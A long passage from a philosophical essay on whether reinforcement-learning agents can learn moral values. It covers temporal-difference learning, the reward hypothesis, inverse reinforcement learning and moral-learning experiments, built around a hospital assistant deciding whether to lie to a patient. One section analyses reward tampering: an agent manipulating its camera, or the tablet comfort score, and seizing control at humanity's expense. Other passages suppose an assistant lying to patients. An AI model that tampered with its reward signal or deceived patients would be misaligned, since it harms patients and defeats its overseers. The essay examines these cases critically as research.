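The usual way to learn these predictions is *temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton developed in the 1980s. Suppose the cumulant is a patient's comfort each day on a scale from 0 to 10, and the discount is 0.9. The assistant currently predicts a total of 40 for a patient who is about to hear the truth, and a total of 50 from the following day onwards. It tells a patient the truth, and her comfort that day is 3. With a step size of 0.1, the assistant calculates

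target = 3 + 0.9 × 50 = 48

error = 48 − 40 = 8

new prediction = 40 + 0.1 × 8 = 40.8

The assistant has learned something after one day, without waiting to see how the patient's life goes. But it has tested one prediction partly against another, the 50, which may also be wrong. It will correct the 50 in the same way the next day. Over many similar patients, with small enough corrections, its predictions should settle close to the true averages.

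The agent could also add up the actual daily scores. The sum never ends, but if the discount is 0.9, everything after the first fifty days can add at most about half a point. General value functions therefore resemble C. I. Lewis's terminating judgments, which also link a way of acting to later experience, but general value functions predict averages and totals.

### The comforting lie as a pair of forecasts

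Suppose the assistant has learned what usually happens to patients like the one asking about her result. If it lies, she is comfortable for three days and then finds out. If it tells the truth, she has two hard days and then regains her composure.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Every later day | Total, discount 0.9 | Total, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 36.26 | 14.5 |
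| Truth | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 56.1 | 8.5 |

With a discount of 0.9, the totals are

lie: 8 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 8 + (0.729 × 2) / (1 − 0.9) = 36.26

truth: 3 + 0.9 × 5 + (0.81 × 6) / (1 − 0.9) = 56.1

So an assistant that maximises the total tells her the truth. With a discount of 0.5, the same daily scores give 14.5 for the lie and 8.5 for the truth, so the assistant lies. The two totals are equal at a discount of about 0.78.

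The assistant can check all four totals, but even if they are all exactly right, none of them is evidence about which discount it ought to use. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. It points out that for common learning methods the discount "actually changes the problem being solved".

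Facts about the patient can guide the choice of discount but can't settle it. Sutton and colleagues note that a discount of 0.9 can be read as a 10 percent chance, after each step, that everything ends. If the assistant takes that ending to be the patient's death, 0.9 fits a patient who can expect to live about ten days and 0.5 fits one who can expect about two. The hospital's records could show which is closer. This is a sensible way to choose, but it assumes that every day she is alive matters equally. The records can't confirm that, and her family might think that her last days matter most.

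Naik, Sutton and colleagues recommend dropping the discount for tasks that go on indefinitely and maximising the average reward per step instead. The truth then has the higher average, 6 against 2. But a long-run average ignores anything that lasts for a limited time, so the truth would still have the higher average if it left her at 0 for a thousand days before she reached 6.

The average also depends on what the assistant can observe. Suppose patients go home after the third day and the assistant never hears from them again. On the ward, lying produces an average comfort of 8, and honesty produces (3 + 5 + 6) / 3, or about 4.7. The assistant would lie to every patient, and none of its forecasts about its own experience would fail. The hospital could have it telephone patients a month later, but someone would have to decide that their comfort at home counts.

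Choosing a signal raises the same problem. Honesty would probably score higher at any discount if the assistant counted the decisions she makes with full knowledge of her illness, but the lie might score higher if it counted quiet evenings for her relatives.

### Accurate predictions that anticipate nothing

It is hard to say what makes one prediction better than another, even before asking what is worth predicting. Kearney and Pilarski used recordings of a person operating a robotic arm. Two learners predicted the angle of the elbow with a discount of 0.99, or about 2.5 seconds ahead. They used the same learning rule and differed only in the features used to describe the situation.

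One learner's predictions rose and fell before the elbow angle did, while the other's followed the angle. The second learner had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Judged by accuracy alone, its predictions were the better candidate for knowledge, but someone building a control system for an artificial limb would want the learner whose predictions rose and fell before the movement did.

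Kearney and Pilarski also argue that accuracy depends on which situations one includes, and that nothing in the world favors one set over another. For example, an assistant that always predicts that tomorrow will be like today is wrong about the deceived patient only once, on the day she discovers the lie. Over a month its record is excellent, but it fails to predict the event it most needed to foresee.

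*What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) showed how such mistakes spread. In a walled pen in the video game Minecraft, an agent learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version of the prediction used what the agent could see, while the other had a single input that never changed, so it could predict a touch only when the agent was already touching the wall. The constant-input version scored better on a standard measure of learning error. The researchers then used each version to train further predictions about what the agent could touch after turning left or right. The predictions that relied on the constant-input version were badly wrong.

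They recommend judging predictions partly by their use, and checking whether an agent's features are relevant to what it is trying to predict. This seems right, but usefulness depends on a purpose. People who use artificial limbs have an obvious one. An agent that has to choose its own predictions needs a purpose before it can tell which of its errors matter, much as Kornblith thought people need goals to have reasons for wanting accurate beliefs.

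### Ring's case for predictive knowledge

Mark Ring defends the most ambitious version of this programme in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021), which he had largely written by 2013. He proposes that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own senses and actions. On this view, to know that my keys are in my pocket is to predict that I will feel them if I put my hand there.

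Ring's main support for this is a thought experiment in which an agent builds twelve layers of predictions. The layers start from pixels and sensors for touch and force. The agent learns to predict what it will sense if it moves, and then to predict how those predictions will change if it does something else. The top layers correspond roughly to rooms and floor plans, although nobody has given the agent the idea of a room.

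If this works, nobody can dismiss a moral belief just because it seems remote from the senses, since the concept of a room is also remote from pixels. The assistant might build predictions that amount to "she is frightened", "she trusts me" and "she would feel betrayed". Ring includes the prediction that giving someone ice cream will probably improve their mood, and calls it "a very complex set of predictions".

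One worry is that the patient's fear seems to be more than anything the assistant could observe, since she might hide it perfectly. Ring can reply that his predictions are about what would happen under many possible ways of acting, including gaining her confidence and asking her a year later. That reply covers most cases, but if she would never tell anyone, her fear makes no difference to anything the assistant could experience, and most people would still think it mattered.

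The more serious difficulty is how such an agent chooses what to do. Ring's agent acquires new behaviours by learning to maximise or minimise predictions it already has. An accurate prediction of the patient's fear can therefore help an agent either calm or terrify her. Ring calls it an open question how an agent should decide which quantities to optimise. In his thought experiment, he chose all the predictions by hand.

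Sutton agrees with Ring about knowledge of the world, but makes an exception for mathematics. In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he explains that mathematics is true in any world and so is not about this one in particular. A non-naturalist might ask for the same exception for basic moral truths, but the agent would still need some way to learn them.

### The reward hypothesis

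Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is reinforcement learning's own answer to the question Ring left open. According to the hypothesis, we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If so, an agent that can predict reward needs no other guide to what to do.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a goal is just a fixed way of behaving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can give the agent a reward of +1 whenever it does what the designer wants and −1 otherwise. A hospital could reward honesty this way. But the hospital would have decided in advance that honesty is right, and the assistant would learn only what its designers reward.

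Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take goals to be preferences between possible courses of events. They prove that, on their interpretation of the hypothesis, a reward and a discount can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions. Four of these come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
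- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it still does when someone mixes each with the same chance of a third.
- If it ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The fifth condition concerns delay. Adding the same step before two prospects must shrink the difference in value between them by a factor fixed for that step. This factor is the discount, so it comes from the agent's preferences, as the reward does. An agent that cares mainly about the patient's next three nights and one that cares about her next three months can both satisfy all five conditions.

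These conditions exclude some familiar moral views. Suppose an assistant prefers a comfortable and honest stay for the patient to an uncomfortable and honest one, and thinks that either is better than any risk of deceiving her. The fourth condition then requires some gamble between the comfortable honest stay and deception to be exactly as good as the uncomfortable honest stay. No such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-million risk of deception makes the gamble worse. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with fixed limits can break the third and fourth conditions. With a single reward, even a very large penalty for deception can be outweighed, so deception can't be forbidden absolutely.

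*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related criticism that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that an agent can't compare with one another. Someone who thinks that being honest with a patient and keeping her comfortable can't be measured on a common scale has to give up that view before writing down a reward.

A defender can answer that no one can live by absolute rules, since every conversation carries some risk of misleading someone, and that people who refuse to weigh honesty against comfort still weigh them whenever they decide what to say. These are good points, but they are arguments about how one ought to choose, and the assistant could not have reached them by predicting its reward more accurately.

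### Sutton's remarks in 2025

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn mainly from text written by people. In the interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton complained that these models have no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. In reinforcement learning, he said, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". People can still give the agent advice, because it can check the advice against the reward.

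When Patel asked what the reward would be for a general agent, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He said the reward in chess is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. He thought animals generally seek pleasure and avoid pain, and that an agent should also get some reward for understanding its surroundings better.

In these remarks, "arbitrary" most naturally means that the theory works for any reward, as arithmetic works for any numbers, and "right" means correct for the task, as when a chess teacher says that a move is right. So Sutton probably did not mean that right and wrong are arbitrary, though the remarks together seem to imply it. Still, his theory gives the agent no other sense of "right" in which it could ask whether the task is a good one.

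Patel later suggested that people should give AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but he thought we could still teach AIs to be honest and to refuse to help with harmful goals. Sutton then proposed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important.

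People can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, so Sutton's question about agreement doesn't show that there are no universal values. His own proposal also sounds like a universal value. He could defend it as a conditional ought, because he had just said that we want to avoid conflict and that people who insist on their own plans for the world's future will come into conflict. But a ruler who was sure of winning every conflict would have little use for this advice. If Sutton thinks that such a ruler also ought to leave people free to refuse, he is relying on something other than a prediction about what the ruler's actions will bring the ruler.

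### Whether such an agent knows only conditional oughts

A reinforcement learner seems able to know only conditional oughts. By comparing the totals 56.1 and 36.26, the assistant learns that it should tell the patient the truth if it aims to give her more comfort, discounted at 0.9, but not that it should tell her the truth whatever its aim. Like the thermostat, it may not even believe the conditional ought, since it only has to pick the larger total.

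The best reply is that the condition always holds for this agent. "To keep her trust, tell her the truth" no longer applies to a nurse who stops caring about trust, but an agent built to maximise reward cannot stop pursuing it. It can therefore infer "tell her the truth" from "to get reward, tell her the truth". Reasons internalists would add that all of anyone's reasons depend on their motives. If they are right, an agent that knew exactly what would bring it reward would know everything it has reason to do. Sutton suggests a similar view in his slides, where he treats reward as the one part of experience "which is good" apart from its relations to other experience, much as Lewis treated experiences that feel good.

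Given this reply, anyone who thinks the agent is missing something has to say what it is missing and how it could find out. But an aim isn't worth having just because an agent can't give it up. An addict may be unable to stop wanting a drug and still doubt that he has any reason to take it, because he also wants other things. The reward learner has no other aims, so it will never have this doubt, but that doesn't show that the doubt would be mistaken.

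Suppose the assistant's reward is the comfort score on a patient's bedside tablet, and the assistant discovers that it can enter tens itself. Entering them is then the right thing to do by Sutton's definition. Its designers would call this a fault and change the reward, with good reason, because they wanted comfortable patients. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a designer's preferences from the agent's own for cases where the two differ. But the designers would then be judging the reward by a standard that the agent doesn't have. They could switch to grounded reward, which comes from measured consequences, but they would still have to choose what to measure.

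An agent might do better if it could revise its aims, as Dewey thought people do. Sutton's current design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), would partly do this. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes how an OaK agent would set problems for itself, like a baby trying to get a toy to make its sound again. Sutton said he couldn't yet show large-scale examples because existing methods don't let networks keep learning reliably. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has since left the programmer John Carmack's company to start his own laboratory.

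An OaK agent could abandon a problem that turned out to be useless, as Dewey's walker abandoned her trip to the lake. But The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists the reward hypothesis among the design's three principles. The agent would therefore judge all its other aims by their contribution to reward and have nothing by which to judge the reward itself, whereas Dewey held that any liking could be questioned.

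In July 2026 Sutton told an audience in Shanghai that an agent's model of the world should let it answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). An agent that trusts only predictions it can check itself could learn to answer this question well, but it could not learn in the same way whether happiness is what one should look for in a job.

The internalist can accept all this and say that different agents have different reasons. Suppose the ward has two assistants, both rewarded for the patient's comfort, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. They agree about how she will feel each day, and neither has made a mistake that further experience could correct. If the internalist is right, each has reason to act as it does, although one would tell the patient the truth and the other would not.

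## Why the same experience fits many different values, 2000 to the present

### Inferring a reward from behavior

If the hospital chooses the wrong reward or discount, the assistant can't discover this by predicting its reward more accurately. An alternative is *value learning*, in which an AI system infers what it should pursue from evidence about people. The assistant could watch a good nurse for a year, work out what she is trying to achieve, and try to achieve it too.

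*Inverse reinforcement learning*, a form of value learning, looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is the best possible, and shows that there can be a great many. One of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, is zero everywhere. If nothing earns any reward, no way of acting does better than any other, so everything the nurse does is consistent with her wanting nothing.

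Ng and Russell therefore gave their program rules for choosing among rewards. It searches for a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and it favors rewards that are small and mostly zero. These rules seem sensible, but the nurse's behavior provides no evidence for them.

A subtler ambiguity is whether she values honesty for itself or for its results. Suppose she always tells patients the truth, and patients who hear the truth trust her the next day. If honesty itself brings her no reward but being trusted the next day brings her 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9, telling the truth is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her and lying is worth 0. If honesty itself brings her 9 and trust brings her nothing, telling the truth is again worth 9 and lying 0, so she acts the same way.

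Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. Let r(s, a) be the reward for doing a in situation s, and let h assign any number you like to each situation. The reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(next situation)] − h(s)

then leads to the same behavior as r. In the nurse's case, h is 10 for being trusted and 0 otherwise. Economists who infer what workers want from the jobs they accept face the same ambiguity, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two fields have been using the same model under different names.

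### Watching the nurse in a second setting

The two accounts of the nurse differ once honesty stops producing trust. Suppose one of her patients is moving to another hospital tonight and will never see her again. If the nurse values only trust, she has no reason to be honest with this patient, but if she values honesty itself, she has as much reason as before.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing someone in a second setting can be enough to identify their rewards. In a ward with three situations and two possible acts in each, there are six rewards to find. Watching the nurse reveals only how often she chooses the first act in each situation, which gives three independent numbers and leaves three free. If the assistant also watches her in a setting where her acts have sufficiently different consequences, it can recover all six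 rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't matter because it never changes which act is best.

Their proof assumes that the assistant knows her discount and the likely consequences of her acts, and that her values are the same in both settings. It also assumes that she chooses acts by a known formula, under which she is more likely to choose an act the more valuable it is to her. An agent that trusts only what it can check can partly test these assumptions together. If no single reward fits her acts in both settings, the assistant knows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

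Other results show what an observer can recover with less evidence or different assumptions. If the assistant already knows the reward for one act in every situation, it can calculate the rest from a single setting. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming these rewards is "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong ones can still fit the behavior perfectly while getting the other rewards wrong. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by assuming that the reward has a simple structure, such as being zero in most cases. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that would lead to roughly the same strategic behavior, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible for an observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

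### A rational nurse and a perverse one

These results assume the assistant knows how the nurse's choices depend on what she wants. But people make mistakes, and the assistant may not know which of her acts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming that people are rational.

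They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would have done with the negative of that reward. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

so a person who pursues R with planner p behaves exactly like a person with the opposite reward and the opposite planner.

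Suppose the nurse has only two options, telling the truth and lying, and always tells the truth. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the nurse | Reward for truth | Reward for lying | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tells the truth whatever the rewards are |

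An assistant that just copied her would be honest on any of these accounts. But designers often want a system to do better than the person it learned from, or to act in situations that person never faced, so they have it pursue the inferred reward efficiently. On the perverse account, an efficient assistant would lie to every patient, because lying earns 0 and telling the truth earns −1.

Watching the nurse for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The assistant could ask her whether she values honesty, but her answer would just be more behavior to interpret. A perverse nurse would want to say no but end up saying yes. Natural selection doesn't help either, because both nurses would leave the same number of descendants.

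Looking inside her brain would not by itself settle what she wants. If researchers found that her decisions maximize some quantity, those same decisions would also minimize its negative, so someone would still have to decide which of the two represents what she wants.

### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Most people will find the perverse account ridiculous and needlessly complicated. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and the assistant could do the same.

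Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the perverse account is hardly more complicated than the rational one, because it adds only two minus signs. If this makes the program five bits longer, and each extra bit halves an account's initial probability, the perverse account starts out 1/32 as likely as the rational one. That ratio never changes, because nothing the nurse does can count against the perverse account.

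The assistant could perhaps tolerate odds of 32 to 1. A more serious problem is that some wrong accounts are probably simpler than the right one. Suppose that the nurse, when exhausted at the end of a night shift, sometimes tells a worried patient that all is well, and later regrets it. We would say that she values honesty but that exhaustion sometimes leads her to lie. A program for this account would have to specify how exhaustion affects her, how strongly, and with which patients. It is simpler to say that she always does exactly what she wants, and to assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. This adds almost nothing to a description of her behavior. An assistant that preferred this simpler account would conclude that she wants to lie to worried patients when she is exhausted.

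Armstrong and Mindermann prove that accounts like this one are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that any account we would endorse is more complicated. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what people want would have to get such details right. I find their argument persuasive, although someone may yet come up with a better measure of simplicity.

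They describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with the nurse's reward as the "ought" and her behavior as the "is". This is a slightly odd way to apply Hume, since what she wants is itself a fact about her. Even if the assistant found out exactly what she wants, it could still ask whether she ought to want it.

### Assumptions about how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that designers will have to build some *normative assumptions* into machines, but they don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. These are assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. When a patient reaches for a glass and knocks it over, everyone in the room thinks she wanted a drink and knocked it over by accident. People agree about cases like this all the time, so they must share normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody could have learned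 these from observation alone.

Simple assumptions are often good enough for inferring what people want or believe from what they do. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred what travelers want from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Other economists have assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred from their play what they believe about their serves. Few people would deny that travelers want to arrive, but colleagues may well disagree about whether a nurse who softens bad news is being kind or losing her nerve. Her behavior is evidence that she values softened news if she is being kind, but evidence of a mistake if she is losing her nerve. The assistant has to assume one or the other before it can learn her values from what she does.

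The assistant might instead learn how people fall short of their goals by watching people whose goals it already knows, an approach that *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. For example, the hospital could record the errors trainees make when asked to make a patient as comfortable as possible, and the assistant could look for the same errors in the nurse's behaviour. This would be strong evidence against the perverse planner if the trainees really adopted the goal they were given and people make similar errors when pursuing their own goals. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a determined sceptic could doubt the first in the same way as before.

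Someone's mistakes can help an observer infer their rewards if the observer has a good model of those mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports an earlier finding that modelling people's systematic irrationality can reveal more about their rewards than assuming they are perfectly rational. One reason may be that a person with a known bias might choose differently under rewards that would all lead a perfectly rational person to the same choice.

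People can also give the assistant feedback directly, but they may not see everything it does. A manager might judge it by patients' charts without hearing its conversations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what an AI system can infer from such feedback if it knows exactly what the person believes after seeing each piece of evidence. Even then, more than one reward may fit all the feedback. A reward that includes honesty in conversation and one that ignores it could produce the same ratings if the manager's beliefs about the conversations never varied.

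### Letting people teach

So far, the nurse has worked as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, thought it would be better for people to teach the learner deliberately. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly, because she doesn't show it where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

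"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to show it.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and unknown to the robot. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that started out thinking every θ equally likely, and that expects her to make whatever she values most, now thinks θ is above 0.5, probably well above it. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, her own work is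 worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she hardly cares which it makes. It makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

The nurse could teach in a similar way by letting the assistant see her tell the truth when a lie would have been easier, or by explaining which of her decisions she regrets. The original game assumed that the person is rational, which the nurse isn't when she is exhausted. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues relaxed that assumption in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), but the robot still needs some model of how her actions depend on what she wants.

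Cooperation probably makes it much easier for a robot to learn what someone wants, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which learns that people want coffee in the morning should want them to get what they want, not want coffee itself. Its designers give it that aim from the start, and nothing it observes supports the aim or could count against it. If the hospital assigned such a robot to the orderly who enjoys frightening patients, the robot would learn that he enjoys this and help him do it.

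### The patient's comfort and the number on the tablet

An agent that learns from its own reward faces a similar ambiguity, even though it receives the reward directly and doesn't have to infer anyone's motives. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that such an agent's experience doesn't determine what it is being rewarded for. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read, so the agent can't tell which it will match in future.

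Suppose again that the assistant's reward is the comfort score on the patient's bedside tablet. It might consider two hypotheses:

- The reward follows the patient's comfort.
- The reward follows the number on the tablet.

As long as patients enter accurate scores, the hypotheses predict the same rewards. Let L be the probability that each of them gives to everything the assistant has experienced. If it started out thinking them equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

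P(comfort | experience) = (0.5 × L) / (0.5 × L + 0.5 × L) = 0.5

The answer is 0.5 after one day and still 0.5 after ten thousand days, however small L becomes. If the assistant had started at 0.9, it would have stayed at 0.9.

One night a visitor leans on the tablet and enters a 9 while the patient is groaning in pain, and the assistant receives a reward of 9. Suppose this had a probability of 0.99 if the reward follows the tablet and 0.01 if it follows her comfort. The assistant's confidence that the reward follows the tablet rises from 0.5 to

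(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

Cohen and his colleagues thought that a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't wait for an accident. It could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera and see which number the reward matched. It would find that the reward matched the camera, and would then try to control what the camera saw. They argued that a very powerful agent would do this at humanity's expense, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously and can test them without risking much reward. (A later section looks at what existing AI systems have done with their reward signals.)

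The test shows what controls the reward. The assistant now knows that entering tens would bring it more reward, but it hasn't learned that it ought to enter them. If hospital staff found that a lamp next to a thermometer was raising the reading, they would move the lamp, not conclude that they had wanted high readings all along. The assistant could enter tens or report that the tablet is unreliable, and both responses are consistent with everything it has observed. If it was built only to maximise reward, it will enter tens, but only because its designers gave it that aim.

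The assistant would have learned no more about what to pursue from the opposite result. If the hospital replaced the tablet with a perfect sensor of comfort, the assistant could confirm that the reward followed comfort, but not that comfort was the right thing to measure.

### Whether ethics is worse off than physics

Rival scientific theories can also fit all the evidence so far. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly what two treatments do to a disease and to patients' blood pressure. Two different models of how the disease works agree with everything the AI has learned. For patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, a different treatment is better under each model. Someone who has watched the AI treat only ordinary patients can't tell which model it uses, or which treatment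 it will choose for patients on the drug.

A trial of the second drug would show which treatment works better, and further observation could resolve many ambiguities about values in the same way. Seeing what happens when a patient changes hospitals can help distinguish trust from honesty, and seeing what happens when someone leans on the tablet can help distinguish comfort from the tablet. In these cases, value learning seems no worse off than astronomy was before anyone had looked for Neptune or Vulcan.

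The rational and perverse accounts of the nurse always lead to the same predictions. The nearest scientific case is the Guru of Sydney's theory about brains in vats, which no failed prediction could correct either. If we can reasonably reject that theory on the basis of standards of simplicity and coherence that we can't check, we may be able to reject the perverse account just as reasonably on the basis of shared assumptions about people.

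But a mistake about the nurse would have much worse results than the mistake of the Guru's followers, who still build sound bridges. An assistant that accepted the perverse account would make the same predictions about the nurse as everyone else, but it would lie to her patients to give her what it thought she wanted. When she found out, she would be horrified and tell it to stop. The assistant would have predicted that too, and would see her protest as another case of her choosing the opposite of what she wants.

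## How people and societies learn morality from feedback, 1990s to the present

### Values attached to acts and values computed from outcomes

People have to learn their values without being given a reward function. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found signals in animals' brains that resemble the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning. Some psychologists have since proposed that people learn much of their morality in a similar way.

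In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently based this proposal on a distinction from reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each act in each kind of situation, and raises or lowers it depending on the results. A *model-based* learner remembers what leads to what, and works out the likely results of each option when it has to choose. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives the example of a man going down to the cellar to replace a burnt-out light bulb. He knows that the switch will do nothing, but he flips it anyway because flipping it has always worked before.

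Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, used the distinction to explain a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to stop it is to drop a large man from a footbridge onto the track. People are much less willing to push him than to flip a switch that opens a trapdoor under him, although he dies either way. Crockett suggested that most of us have learned from childhood that pushing people leads to tears and punishment, while flipping switches does not. She also thought that a reflex to hold back when we expect something horrible adds to the reluctance, and that the final judgment combines both influences with a comparison of the outcomes.

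On this account, a nurse may feel that lying to the patient is wrong, even when she is sure that this lie would do good, because her earlier lies ended badly. Her feeling would then summarize past results. It could be as useless as flipping the switch, or it could be a better guide than her calculations, which may leave something out.

### Harmless acts that feel wrong

If people store values for acts, an act that usually does harm should feel bad even when they know it is harmless. Cushman and three colleagues tested this in 2012 by asking volunteers to carry out pretend attacks, such as hammering a trouser leg that contained only a plastic pipe, or pulling the trigger of a heavy fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face. The volunteers knew that nobody would get hurt. Their blood vessels tightened more, a sign of stress, when they performed the pretend attacks than when they watched someone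 else perform them or made equally strenuous movements that did not resemble attacks.

The comparison with watching suggests that the volunteers were reacting to more than the thought of a victim. But the experiment doesn't show where the reaction came from. The volunteers may have learned it from experience or from their parents, or inherited some of it.

Later results are mixed. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020), the people who relied most on stored values when learning to avoid harming others were also the most opposed to harming an innocent person for the greater good. The correlation was moderate (0.37) in a sample of 36. *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they acted out the choice than when they judged a written story. This held even when they used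 a device that felt like a human body, although a stored aversion to pushing should have made them less willing. Perhaps seeing the other victims die mattered more to them than the physical act.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tried to change people's moral views by giving them feedback, which none of the experiments above did. They ran four experiments with 2,328 people. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other broke it for the sake of better expected results. After each choice, participants read what happened. For half of them, breaking the rule always turned out well and following it always turned out badly. For the other half,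 it was the reverse.

In the first experiment, the share of people choosing to break the rule rose from 52 to 68 percent in the group for whom breaking it worked, and fell from 56 to 44 percent in the other group. Their general opinions shifted too. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Those who had seen rule-breaking succeed gave the first charity about £98 on average, and the others about £87. The third experiment, with twice as many people, detected no effect on donations across all participants, but did find one among those who seemed to have learned about rules in general rather than about particular acts. In the fourth, participants who learned in this general way applied the lesson in what looked like an unrelated study about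 two hours later.

Maier and colleagues also adapted Cushman's method, asking participants to imagine harmless versions of harmful acts, and found no difference between the groups. So the feedback changed what people expected to result from breaking rules, but apparently not how such acts felt. Thirteen stories may be too few to change a feeling that took years to develop.

These participants learned from consequences, but it is less clear that they learned anything about morality. The researchers decided in advance which choices would turn out well, so two people who started with the same views could leave with opposite convictions, each well supported by what they had seen. The participants also judged the outcomes by their own values. They therefore learned a conditional ought, that people should follow the rules (or break them) to get results they already consider good. Maier and colleagues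 conclude that nearly everyone may be learning from consequences, including people who say that consequences don't matter. They may well be right, but that would explain how people come to rely on rules and leave open whether good consequences are all that makes an act right.

### Learning to benefit someone else

Moral learning needs feedback about other people as well as oneself. In 2016 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues had people in a brain scanner repeatedly choose between two symbols, one of which was more likely to earn a reward. The reward went to the participant, to another person or to nobody. People learned to earn rewards for the other person, but more slowly than for themselves. Part of the brain's anterior cingulate cortex tracked prediction errors only when the other person stood to gain. Participants who scored higher on an empathy test learned faster for others.

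A later study of adolescents, *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, also found that more empathic people did better at earning rewards for others. But they changed their estimates less after each result, so they seem to have done better by averaging over more trials.

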